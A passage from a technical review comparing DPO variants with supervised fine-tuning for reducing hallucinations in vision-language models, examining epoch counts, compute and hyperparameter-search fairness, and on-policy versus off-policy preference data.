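The number of epochs matters more. On LLaVA-Med, all nine DPO variants beat SFT after one epoch, when SFT scored 0.38 and had not yet improved on the untuned model. After five epochs, SFT had risen to 0.42 and all nine variants scored below it because their own scores had fallen. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such reversal. Three epochs is a reasonable middle choice, but a group that trained for only one could have reported that all nine DPO variants beat SFT on LLaVA-Med.

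Kim and colleagues infer that DPO's benefits "may stem largely from additional training rather than preference optimization itself". Similar accuracy is consistent with that, but two kinds of training can reach the same score by changing a model in different ways, and the tests with longer answers suggest that they did so here.

### Where DPO and SFT diverge

For image captions, Kim and colleagues split each reference caption into single statements and had GPT-4o compare them with the model's output. Completeness measures how much of the reference the output conveys, and contradiction is the percentage of reference statements the output contradicts.

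| Training | LLaVA-Med: completeness | Contradiction | HuatuoGPT-Vision: completeness | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.11 | 19.56 | 20.97 | 29.58 |
| SFT | 9.66 | 20.43 | 21.03 | 27.15 |
| Text-Hallu | 12.22 | 13.93 | 21.48 | 26.86 |
| Image-Noise | 8.22 | 9.35 | 22.26 | 24.69 |

On LLaVA-Med, Image-Noise cut contradictions by more than half, while SFT slightly increased them. Image-Noise also lowered completeness by a tenth, so the model may have avoided some errors by saying less. Saying less can't be the whole explanation, since Text-Hallu reduced contradictions by 29% and raised completeness by a third. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, where SFT also helped, Image-Noise did better than SFT on both measures.

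On LLaVA-Med's captions, contradiction scores fell to between 9.35 and 13.93 for the five of nine variants without a supervised term. The other four stayed between 19.15 and 21.23, close to SFT and the untuned model. These four include either an SFT loss or, in mDPO, an anchor that keeps the chosen answer probable. Training towards the chosen answer seems to have cancelled the benefit of training away from the rejected one in LLaVA-Med. The pattern does not appear on HuatuoGPT-Vision, so it may depend on the model, and the test has only 164 images.

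In radiology reports, SFT lowered LLaVA-Med's completeness from 15.83 to 10.96 and raised contradictions from 11.90 to 13.64. Eight of the nine DPO variants had higher completeness than SFT, but only two improved on the untuned model, so DPO's advantage over SFT was mostly a smaller loss of completeness.

Two annotators with medical training also examined answers from LLaVA-Med and three tuned versions. In 40 captions per model, they found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% for the untuned model, 85% after SFT, 67.5% after MMedPO and 50% after Text-Hallu. The difference between SFT and Text-Hallu is 14 captions, which is unlikely to be chance. Many of the remaining errors were minor, and the share of minor errors rose from 7.5% to 30% with Text-Hallu. SFT and Text-Hallu had almost the same accuracy on questions, at 41.0 and 41.3, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference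 in captions.

Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs targeting errors they had seen, such as confusing left with right. GPT-4o changed only the relevant word in the answer, and the rejected image differed from the original in the same respect. Training LLaVA-Med on 10,000 such pairs raised its accuracy to 45.6, 4.6 points above SFT and 3.6 above the best earlier variant.

This lead is well beyond the estimated noise, but the SFT model is no longer a proper control for it, because the targeted pairs came from examples that contained certain keywords, while SFT used the general sample. Three versions of the targeted training, with rejected answers, rejected images or both, scored 45.5, 45.6 and 45.4. All three used the selected images and correct answers, so the selection may have produced part of the gain. SFT on the selected examples alone would test this.

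### SFT controls on general hallucination benchmarks

The medical results only partly carry over to general benchmarks. Accuracy on short questions is most comparable to POPE, where Sun and colleagues' added SFT data also accounted for most of the improvement. The contradiction score is closer to CHAIR and MMHal-Bench, where DPO often did better than SFT. Judging by the rate of severe errors, the base models also performed much worse on medical images than LLaVA-1.5 does on everyday photographs, and both medical models had already been trained on the same examples.

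Zhu and colleagues ran SFT controls on LLaVA-1.5-7B and evaluated them on general benchmarks. They took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: OCRVQA (questions about book covers), TextCaps (short captions) and LLaVA-150k (long answers). GT-DPO, the closest match to SFT, uses the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. SeVa and SIMA build their pairs from the model's own answers. Each cell gives the scores for the three datasets in the order listed above, and CHAIR is the average of CHAIRs and CHAIRi.

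| Training | POPE | CHAIR (lower is better) | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 32.0 | 2.80 |
| SFT | 87.0 / 86.3 / 86.3 | 34.0 / 30.5 / 29.1 | 2.76 / 2.83 / 2.91 |
| GT-DPO | 84.3 / 86.5 / 85.9 | 31.5 / 29.2 / 30.7 | 2.90 / 2.83 / 2.80 |
| SeVa | 86.6 / 86.3 / 85.6 | 27.3 / 26.3 / 28.2 | 3.00 / 2.90 / 2.94 |
| SIMA | 86.2 / 85.9 / 86.9 | 29.4 / 27.6 / 26.2 | 2.93 / 2.87 / 2.97 |
| nSFT | 87.1 / 87.2 / 87.4 | 26.5 / 26.2 / 25.4 | 2.93 / 2.97 / 3.02 |

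Zhu and colleagues conclude that plain SFT is inferior to DPO, but the result depends on the DPO method. Against GT-DPO, SFT wins four of the nine comparisons, loses four and ties one. SeVa and SIMA do better than SFT on CHAIR with every dataset, by 0.9 to 6.7 points. However, their chosen answers also differ, so their lead could come from the source of the answers as well as from the preference loss. The MMHal-Bench differences are all too small to interpret on 96 questions.

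The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own method, nSFT, which turns the information in the rejected answers into supervised examples. If the model mistakes a travel book for a recipe book, nSFT adds the questions "Is this a travel book?" (yes) and "Is this a recipe book?" (no) to the training data. For captions, GPT-4 finds the mistakes and writes the questions. Training on these examples along with the original answers gives the best POPE and CHAIR scores with all three datasets.

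If the result holds up, a VLM needs to learn about its own mistakes but can do so without a preference loss. The comparison is not quite even, because nSFT trains on additional text, which for captions comes from GPT-4. nSFT's yes/no questions also resemble those in POPE, although that resemblance would not explain the lower CHAIR scores. Zhu and colleagues still found preference methods more effective at removing a model's worst sentences, much as Text-Hallu removed severe errors from the medical captions.

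## Matching compute and hyperparameter search

On LLaVA-Med, whether SFT or DPO performed better depended on the number of epochs. A comparison can therefore be unequal even when both methods use the same base model and dataset, because one trains for longer or because its developers put more effort into tuning its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and β).

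### What a training run costs

The table lists the costs that can differ between methods and how far recent papers report them.

| Cost | How it differs | What papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | Pairs × epochs ÷ batch size | Wu and colleagues give all three numbers; Qiu and colleagues omit the batch size |
| Weights trained | All of them, or small added matrices (LoRA) | Often given, with the size of the matrices |
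| Passes per pair | Two answers for DPO, more for most variants | Readers can work it out from the loss |
| Sampling | None during offline DPO, several answers per prompt in reinforcement learning | The number of answers, but not always the time |
| Rounds | One, or several of sampling, labelling and training | Wu and colleagues mention four for their RLAIF-V data |
| Labelling | People, GPT-4V or a larger open model | Sometimes a price or an estimate in GPU-hours |
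| Settings tried | From one to several hundred | Often a range for the new method and less for the baseline |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to each large weight matrix. At rank 128, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about 1 million trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Two LoRA runs can scale the added part differently, because LoRA usually multiplies it by a scaling factor divided by the rank, which is 2 for Amirloo and colleagues (256/128) and 8 for Qiu and colleagues (256/32).

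Methods trained for the same number of epochs can also use different amounts of compute, because they run different numbers of passes per preference pair. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training on one answer takes about as much as three forward passes, and running it through the frozen reference model adds one more. If all answers are equally long, an SFT control needs the equivalent of 3 forward passes per example, DPO 8, mDPO 12 and EMPO 16. Matching SFT and DPO on compute would therefore give SFT nearly three epochs for each epoch of DPO.

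Few papers give enough detail to compare total training compute, but *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses DPO to stop VLMs from accepting false assumptions, as when someone asks about the colour of a chair that isn't in the image. The table compares its method, HalluVL-DPO, with DA-DPO and EMPO. A dash means the training description doesn't give the figure.

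| Run | Pairs | Epochs | Hours | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 180k | 1 | 7 | – | – |
| DA-DPO on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, all weights | 180k | 1 | 22 | – | – |
| EMPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, POVID data | 17k | 4 | 4 | 8 A100s | 32 |
| EMPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V data | 81k | 4 | about 12 | 8 A100s | about 96 |
| HalluVL-DPO on either 7B model, LoRA | 20k | – | 6 | 1 A100 | 6 |

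DA-DPO reports training hours but not the number of GPUs, so its hours could mean very different amounts of compute. Its 22-hour run also differs from its 7-hour run in both base model and tuning method (full tuning instead of LoRA). Even the number of preference pairs is a poor guide to training time. EMPO's RLAIF-V dataset is 4.7 times as large as its POVID dataset, but training on it took only about three times as long, perhaps because its answers are shorter.

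These hours cover training but not data preparation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring the difficulty of their 180,000 pairs takes 40.7 hours on an A100, nearly all of it to compute a LLaVA model's log-probabilities. They consider this a small amount of compute because training and running a reward model would take about 282 hours. But their baseline, plain DPO, needs neither difficulty scores nor a reward model. When DA-DPO is applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the scoring model is also the reference model, and DPO has to compute the same log-probabilities anyway. An implementation that saved them could avoid most of the extra compute.

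Repeated rounds of data generation can hide a larger difference in compute. According to Wu and colleagues, another VLM, MiniCPM-V 2.5, ranked pairs of LLaVA-1.5's answers in four iterations to produce the RLAIF-V data. Their 12 hours presumably exclude the time spent generating and ranking those answers. Other groups can skip this work by downloading the finished pairs, but they have to do it themselves if they want to repeat the procedure on a new base model.

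### How many settings each method gets

Amirloo and colleagues describe their search in unusual detail. For the offline, online and mixed DPO runs, they tried four learning rates for the main model, three for the layer that connects it to the image encoder, three training lengths (3, 5 and 7 epochs) and three batch sizes. They also tried four values of β for DPO, from 0.05 to 0.5, and three each for IPO and SLiC. A full grid would have 432 combinations for DPO and 324 each for IPO and SLiC. They don't say how many of these they ran.

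They report the best result for each method but not the settings that produced it. One row in their tables could come from three epochs and the next from seven, so even runs on the same dataset could differ in compute by a factor of 2.3. They also don't mention a separate validation set in the appendix, so they may have chosen the settings using the same benchmarks that appear in the results.

Amirloo and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning runs much more briefly. For PPO, they report one learning rate, one batch size and three epochs. For RLOO, they report one learning rate, two epochs and a β of 0.4, which gave the best balance between reward and the KL penalty. They did compare several values of β, and they say their results come from the best PPO and RLOO models. But the search they report for DPO is far wider, which weakens their finding that reinforcement learning did not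 reliably beat it, since better settings might have helped PPO.

### The Antidote baseline before and after a search

Khayatan and colleagues show how much a hyperparameter search can change a baseline. They compared HalluVL-DPO with Antidote, an earlier method with a similar aim. Antidote's preference data and tuned weights are not public, so they rebuilt the dataset with the published mix of question types. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on it with DPO in two separate runs, one with Antidote's published hyperparameters and one with the best ones from their own search.

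The HalluScope benchmark has two kinds of question about objects that are plausible but absent. A recognition question asks whether the object is there. A presupposition question assumes it is there, and the score is the percentage of answers that don't accept that assumption. CP-Bench also contains questions with false premises.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with | HalluScope: presupposition | HalluScope: recognition | CP-Bench: false premises | CHAIRs (lower is better) | MME perception |
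|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.85 | 58.50 | 0.54 | 53.0 | 1,493 |
| Antidote, published settings | 39.91 | 60.05 | 27.70 | 16.2 | 1,423 |
| Antidote, searched settings | 81.78 | 53.90 | 78.51 | 22.2 | 1,220 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 83.54 | 76.50 | 71.22 | 12.0 | 1,360 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted pairs | 84.65 | 81.28 | 73.51 | 14.8 | 1,315 |

The hyperparameter search more than doubled Antidote's presupposition score. HalluVL-DPO's lead over Antidote fell from 43.6 points to 1.8, and the lead of its weighted version fell from 44.7 to 2.9. On CP-Bench, the re-tuned Antidote overtook both versions. If Khayatan and colleagues had used only the published settings, readers would have credited HalluVL-DPO with a large advantage that came almost entirely from Antidote's hyperparameters.

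The search lowered Antidote's recognition score by 6 points, which widened HalluVL-DPO's lead on those questions from 16.5 points to 22.6. It also worsened Antidote's CHAIRs and MME results. HalluVL-DPO therefore still looks better overall, but now because it does less damage to other scores while rejecting false premises about as well as the re-tuned Antidote.

Antidote's published settings were chosen for its original dataset and may have suited the rebuilt one poorly. They also included a batch size of 64, while HalluVL-DPO used 16 on LLaVA. With 20,000 pairs, Antidote would get about 310 updates per epoch and HalluVL-DPO about 1,250. Too few updates could explain some of the original gap, but the paper doesn't list the settings the search selected for Antidote.

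The search covered only two LoRA ranks and three batch sizes, with the LoRA scaling factor tied to the rank, so there were six combinations. At 6 GPU-hours per run, one search takes 36 GPU-hours. Khayatan and colleagues chose the settings based on hallucination benchmarks while trying to avoid losses on other tasks, and they don't describe a separate validation set. Choosing a different run from the six might have given Antidote a lower presupposition score and a higher MME score.

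### Selecting the best of many runs

Some of what a search gains is a real improvement and some is luck. To see how much luck alone can add, suppose that a group tries $n$ settings that are in fact equally good. Each run's score varies around the same mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, following a normal distribution. The expected score of the best run is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n s, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

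where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The table takes $s$ to be 1 point and compares the best run with a single run of an equally good baseline.

| Settings tried | Expected lead from luck | Chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 points | 50% |
| 6 | 1.3 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 95% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 99% |
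| 432 | 3.0 points | 99.8% |

If the new method were tried with 20 settings and the baseline with one, the new method's best score would be higher 20 times out of 21 even if the two were equally good. A standard deviation of 1 point is plausible for LLaVA-Bench, where two of the Apple team's models tuned on nearly identical samples of RLHF-V differed by 1.5 points. The example exaggerates the effect of luck, since some real settings are better than others and part of the gain from a search is real. Luck of this size could not have raised Antidote's score by 42 points.

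Giving every method the same number of trials removes most of the bias, because each method's best run benefits from about the same amount of luck. It doesn't make the scores accurate, and a method whose runs vary more will still gain more from picking the best run.

A separate validation set helps researchers avoid favoring settings that happen to suit the test questions. They choose the settings on validation questions and run the test benchmarks only on the chosen model. The validation images should not appear in the training data or the test benchmarks, which takes some care because many of these datasets use COCO. Wu and colleagues instead chose the weight that EMPO gives to important words by comparing hallucination rates on Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, two of the tests in their main results. Plain DPO has no such weight, so it could not benefit from the same tuning.

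Luck can also come from the training run, since a starting number called the seed determines the order of the examples and other random choices. A validation set doesn't remove this luck, because a model that turned out well by chance may also do well on the test. The remedy is to retrain at the chosen setting with new seeds and report the average of those runs, excluding the run selected in the search.

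Qiu and colleagues ran DPO and DA-DPO with three seeds when they tracked rewards on held-out pairs, and the curves barely differed between seeds. That is reassuring, but rewards are averaged over many pairs, and two models with similar rewards can still answer benchmark questions differently. Their results tables give one score per model and don't show how much scores vary between seeds.

### What a small matched study would cost

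A study with two 7-billion-parameter base models, four methods and three seeds needs 24 final runs. The methods could be an SFT control, DPO, mDPO and LBP, since all four can train on the same stored pairs. If each method also gets its own hyperparameter search on each base model, with one run per setting, the total number of runs depends mostly on the size of that search.

| Settings per method and base | Search runs | Final runs | Total at 6 GPU-hours per run | Total at 32 GPU-hours per run |
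|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with settings fixed in advance | 0 | 24 | 144 | 768 |
| 6 | 48 | 24 | 432 | 2,304 |
| 20 | 160 | 24 | 1,104 | 5,888 |

The lower compute figure per run comes from HalluVL-DPO, which used 20,000 pairs and LoRA, and the higher one from EMPO on POVID data. The middle row would take 2 to 12 days on eight A100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $864 to $4,608. These are rough averages, because an SFT run takes less compute than a DPO run and an mDPO run takes more. Adding a reinforcement learning method would raise the total. Online training in *OViP*, for example, took about 119 GPU-hours, including image generation.

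Researchers can reduce judging by scoring the search runs with a validation test that needs no judge model, such as yes/no questions or CHAIR. GPT-4 then rates only the 24 final models, which means 2,304 answers on MMHal-Bench.

Three seeds give limited precision. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.82$ points. Estimating that standard deviation from all 24 runs gives 16 degrees of freedom, so a difference on one base model would have to exceed about 1.7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Averaged over both base models, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points. Neither threshold accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions or for the number of pairs of methods compared. The study could detect a difference as large as HalluVL-DPO's on recognition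 questions, but many of the gains in this literature would be too small to detect.

### Same settings or the same search budget

Researchers differ in what they hold constant to make a comparison fair. Wang and colleagues gave mDPO and DPO the same settings, while Kim and colleagues tuned SFT and DPO separately.

Using the same settings for every method takes little compute and prevents the selection of lucky runs. It also makes an ablation easy to interpret. If a new loss adds one term to DPO and nothing else changes, the term must account for any reliable difference. But the shared settings may suit one method better, depending on how they were chosen. A setting may not even mean the same thing in two methods. Amirloo and colleagues searched β between 0.05 and 0.5 for DPO but between 0.8 and 1.0 for IPO, so the ranges did not overlap.

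DA-DPO shows how much the choice of rule matters. In their main results, Qiu and colleagues used a β of 0.2 for DA-DPO, the best of four values they tried, but kept DPO at 0.1 because earlier work had used that value. An appendix gives results for both methods at all four values. The scores below are the percentages of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER responses that contain a hallucination.

| β | DPO | DA-DPO | DA-DPO's lead |
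|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 29.4 | 25.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 2.4 |

The main table compares 28.0 with 35.7, a lead of 7.7 points. With equal β, the lead is between 2.0 and 3.6 points, and comparing each method's best value also gives 3.6, so either way the lead is less than half the published one. β may not be the only cause, because Qiu and colleagues downloaded the DPO checkpoint used at 0.1, and its other training settings may differ.

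Using the same β doesn't quite put DPO and DA-DPO on equal terms either, because DA-DPO multiplies β by a factor between 1 and 2 for each pair, depending on its difficulty. Given how Qiu and colleagues normalise the difficulty scores, this factor should average about 1.5. DA-DPO at β = 0.2 is then closer in strength to DPO at β = 0.3, which it beats by only 1.4 points.

Changing DPO's β to 0.2 shrinks DA-DPO's lead on GQA from 14.5 points to 1.3 but widens its lead on SeedBench, a multiple-choice test, from 7.1 to 16.9. DA-DPO still has the lower AMBER rate at every β, so its advantage on AMBER is probably real but much smaller than it appears in the main table.

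With an equal search budget, researchers don't have to decide which settings correspond across methods, and the comparison is closer to what a developer would do before using a method. But six trials cover a method with one important setting better than a method with three. Researchers also choose the search range, and they know more about which values suit their own method. The budget must also be defined in either trials or compute, because six DPO runs use about as much compute as three EMPO runs on the same number of pairs.

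An equal budget in GPU-hours seems the better rule for ranking different methods, because shared settings can leave one method badly tuned, as Antidote was. Shared settings are usually enough for testing a single added term, provided that the baseline works well with them. If researchers publish the score of every run in a search, as Qiu and colleagues did for β, readers can compare the methods at matching settings, at their best settings, or after any smaller number of trials.

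## Choosing base models, and allowing for where the preference data came from

A comparison of two methods can be unfair even when they share a base model, a dataset and a search budget, because one may be better at handling answers that the base model would be very unlikely to write. Such answers are called off-policy for that model, while those it would produce with appreciable probability are on-policy. The same preference pairs can therefore be on-policy for one base model and off-policy for another.

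### Who wrote the answers

The table shows where the answers in five datasets came from. Most entries come from a list by Amirloo and colleagues, and the last column is inferred from the two before it. NLF is a set of 63,000 pairs made for DRESS, another VLM.

| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Most likely on-policy for |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA's SFT data | Chosen answers with errors from GPT-4V | LLaVA models (chosen answers only) |
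| RLHF-V, first release | Muffin's answers, corrected by people | Muffin's answers | Muffin |
| NLF | DRESS's answers, refined after criticism from GPT-4 | DRESS's answers | DRESS |
| VLFeedback | 12 VLMs | The same 12 VLMs | LLaVA-1.5, in part |
| RLAIF-V, 7B run | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |

About 35% of VLFeedback's answers come from LLaVA-1.5 models and 37% from GPT-4V, so even this varied dataset suits some base models better than others.

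Suppose a group compares plain DPO with a variant that adds a supervised loss on the chosen answers. With RLAIF-V's pairs and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the supervised loss adds little because the model already writes such answers. On a base model from another family, the same loss might help a lot. Each result would be correct for its own setting but wouldn't show which method is better in general.

### How DPO's weight shrinks

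In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns very little from off-policy chosen answers under DPO. They note that RLAIF-V, whose pairs come from the model being tuned, outscores POVID, RLHF-V and HA-DPO. But these methods also differ in dataset size and number of training rounds, so the scores are weak evidence. Their argument from DPO's gradient is stronger.

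As shown above, DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, where $h = \beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)$. (The paper's equation is right, but the text below it has the wrong sign inside $\sigma$.) The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one's probability doesn't change. Log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

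| Rise in the chosen answer's log-probability | h | Weight σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.27 |
| 30 nats | 3 | 0.047 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 |

In an invented example, an off-policy answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −200, while the model's own answers of that length average −50. If training raises the off-policy answer by 50 nats, to −150, the answer becomes 5 × 10²¹ times as probable and the pair's weight falls to about 1% of its starting value. The answer is still 100 nats below the model's usual answers, so in practice the model will never write it.

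The effect depends on answer length. A 50-nat rise is half a nat per token for a 100-token answer, but a five-token answer would need a rise of 10 nats per token to lose the same weight. The effect may also be smaller for edited pairs, because their shared opening words cancel. In RLHF-V's pairs, only a few words may be off-policy.

Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, but longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. In the example, the model's own answers have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so a threshold that suits short answers would exclude most long ones. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, which is a better measure.

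They measured it on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Plain DPO hardly changed the average, while supervised training followed by DPO clearly raised it. This supports the claim that plain DPO learned little from these answers, but fits the proposed mechanism less well. If the chosen answers barely became more probable, their rise probably did not reduce the weight much. The rejected answers may have become much less probable instead, or DPO's updates may have been too small. The supervised step used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate for DPO. Recording $h$ during training would help distinguish these explanations.

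### Whether off-policy answers can be learned at all

Yang and colleagues go further and say that a strictly off-policy answer can "never" be learned under the RLHF objective. They argue that the KL divergence becomes infinite if the tuned model gives some probability to an answer whose reference probability approaches zero.

That is true in the limit, but VLMs compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every answer therefore has a positive reference probability $q$, apart from rounding. If tuning raises it to $p$ and scales all other answers down equally, the divergence is

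$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Raising the answer at −200 nats to a probability of one half requires a KL divergence of 99.3 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 9.9 units of reward. The best model under the objective would give this answer a probability of one half if its reward were 20 units above that of the alternatives, which is a very large but finite advantage.

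Yu, Xu and colleagues make a similar argument in their December 2025 paper on on-policy data. They assume that the reward can multiply an answer's probability only by a bounded amount, but DPO sets no such bound. Its loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, and the weight never reaches zero. In practice, though, a run of a few epochs may stop long before an improbable answer becomes likely.

The difficulty also arises with reinforcement learning, although Yang and colleagues say it arises only with DPO. PPO cannot reward a good answer that the VLM never samples.

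### What the supervised step adds in OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy is On-Policy Alignment (OPA), a supervised step before DPO. The base model writes answers, and GPT-4V corrects them with as few changes as possible. The base model is then trained on the corrected answers and on reference answers to the same prompts. DPO starts from the resulting checkpoint and also uses it as the reference model, so the penalty applies only to changes made after the supervised step. DPO here includes mDPO's image term and anchor.

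The ablations cover each stage alone and both together. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Training | AMBER Hal (lower is better) | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, responses (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Supervised step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
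| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Supervised step only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO stage only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Both | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

The supervised step alone achieves between 50% and 65% of the full method's reduction in hallucination. It also slightly raises coverage, whereas the full method lowers it.

If the on-policy argument is right, DPO should also remove a larger share of the remaining hallucinations when it follows the supervised step than when it doesn't. It did so in three of the four cases.

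| Relative reduction from the DPO stage | Without the supervised step | After the supervised step |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 35% | 50% |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 59% | 54% |
| 13B, AMBER | 14% | 40% |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 36% | 48% |

The 13B results support the argument well, but the 7B results are mixed. Without the supervised step, DPO still cut the 7B model's hallucinating responses on Object HalBench by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that effective learning from off-policy answers is nearly impossible. The rejected answers may explain much of this reduction, since the model had written them itself.

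A further control could test whether the supervised examples need to match the DPO pairs. Researchers would give the base model the same amount of supervised training on other good answers, then run DPO on the original pairs. If this worked equally well, the benefit would come from extra supervised training in general.

The dataset's origin also affects the claim of data efficiency. Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples and compared their results with those of RLAIF-V, which used 16,000. But they sampled their examples from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its preferred answers as their reference answers, so their method benefited from the earlier project's labelling. Their abstract reports an additional reduction of 13.26% on AMBER compared with RLAIF-V. Their method reaches a rate of 11.6% and RLAIF-V reaches 16.2%, and the 4.6-point difference is 13.26% of the untuned model's rate of 34.7%.

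### Own answers and reference answers

In the matched runs by Yu, Xu and colleagues, which differed only in the source of the chosen answers, the model's own answers gave better results. Scores from the other stages make this result easier to interpret. Every run below uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the second-round runs all start from the model in the second row.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench: mean | MMHal-Bench: responses with a hallucination |
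|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 2.01 | 61% |
| First round, reference answers chosen | 48.7% | 2.53 | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers chosen | 24.3% | 2.40 | 48% |
| Second round, own answers chosen | 13.7% | 2.86 | 34% |
| Second round, own answers without filtering | 19.0% | 2.14 | 65% |

Using reference answers again in the second round lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 24 points, about 70% of the reduction with the model's own answers. The model could therefore still learn from off-policy chosen answers, as measured by this test. On MMHal-Bench, the second round with reference answers brought no clear improvement, while using the model's own answers lowered the hallucination rate by 16 points.

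The last row shows that on-policy data alone is not enough. In the main method, a classifier labels five sampled answers to each prompt, and the researchers discard prompts for which all five answers or none contain hallucinations. Without this filter, the training set nearly doubled, but the model hallucinated on 65% of MMHal-Bench questions, more than it did after training on reference answers. If all the samples contain a mistake, the "chosen" answer does too, and DPO makes that answer more likely. Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data therefore also reflect how accurate the chosen answers are.

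Yu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that a dominant hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training. It compares the probability of a hallucinated token with that of a correct one after a single update, but the inequality excludes the token on which the model trains. In the hydrant example, the proof would show that training on "yellow" does not let another correct word, such as "golden", overtake "red", but it would not rule out "yellow" itself overtaking "red", which is the aim of the training. The conclusion drawn from the proof is too broad because it covers every correct token.

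### Stored and online pairs from the RLHF-V prompts

RLHF-V's dataset is a clearer case of data that suits some base models poorly. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on its stored pairs and, separately, on pairs that the model generated for the same prompts during training. LLaVA-1.6-34B judged the new pairs.

| Training | POPE | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
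| None | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| Online DPO | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |

The two versions score the same on MMHalBench-V, but online DPO scores 9 points higher on LLaVA-Bench and keeps the untuned model's recall. Most of the loss in helpfulness disappeared when training used the model's own answers. A team that used only the stored pairs might have concluded that this loss was unavoidable when reducing hallucination this much.

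The stored pairs also changed the model substantially, contrary to the theory that DPO learns little from off-policy data. The model may have picked up the style of the stored answers, such as saying less, as well as their greater accuracy.

The two runs also used different judges, because people labelled the stored pairs. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the 34B model's choices matched 94% of the labels on held-out RLHF-V pairs. The answers themselves are a more likely cause. The team could have checked this by sampling both answers from LLaVA-1.6-7B before training and labelling them with the 34B model, which would have kept the data on-policy without online training.

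### Results that changed between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6

The reversals between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 also appear on MM-Vet. In the POVID paper, Zhou and colleagues found that every preference dataset they tested raised LLaVA-1.5's score. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on three of these datasets, all six runs scored below the untuned model's 43.94.

| Data | Change in MM-Vet, full dataset | Change in MM-Vet, 5,000 pairs |
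|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | −0.09 | −0.73 |
| POVID | −3.34 | −0.55 |
| RLHF-V | −6.78 | −4.22 |

The changes for VLFeedback are too small to interpret, but the full POVID and RLHF-V datasets did noticeable harm. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the data lacks the specialised knowledge needed to improve a stronger model. LLaVA-1.5 had more to gain, since it scored only 31.8 even after tuning with POVID, about 12 points below untuned LLaVA-1.6. They also say that larger datasets moved the score further from the baseline, which holds for POVID and RLHF-V but not for VLFeedback, the largest of the three.

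POVID's second training stage, which uses noisy images, also stopped helping. It had improved every score discussed above on LLaVA-1.5, but adding it to DPO on 5,000 POVID pairs lowered seven of eight scores on LLaVA-1.6. MMHalBench-V fell from 2.93 to 2.64 and LLaVA-Bench from 81.89 to 80.15, while POPE rose by 0.15.

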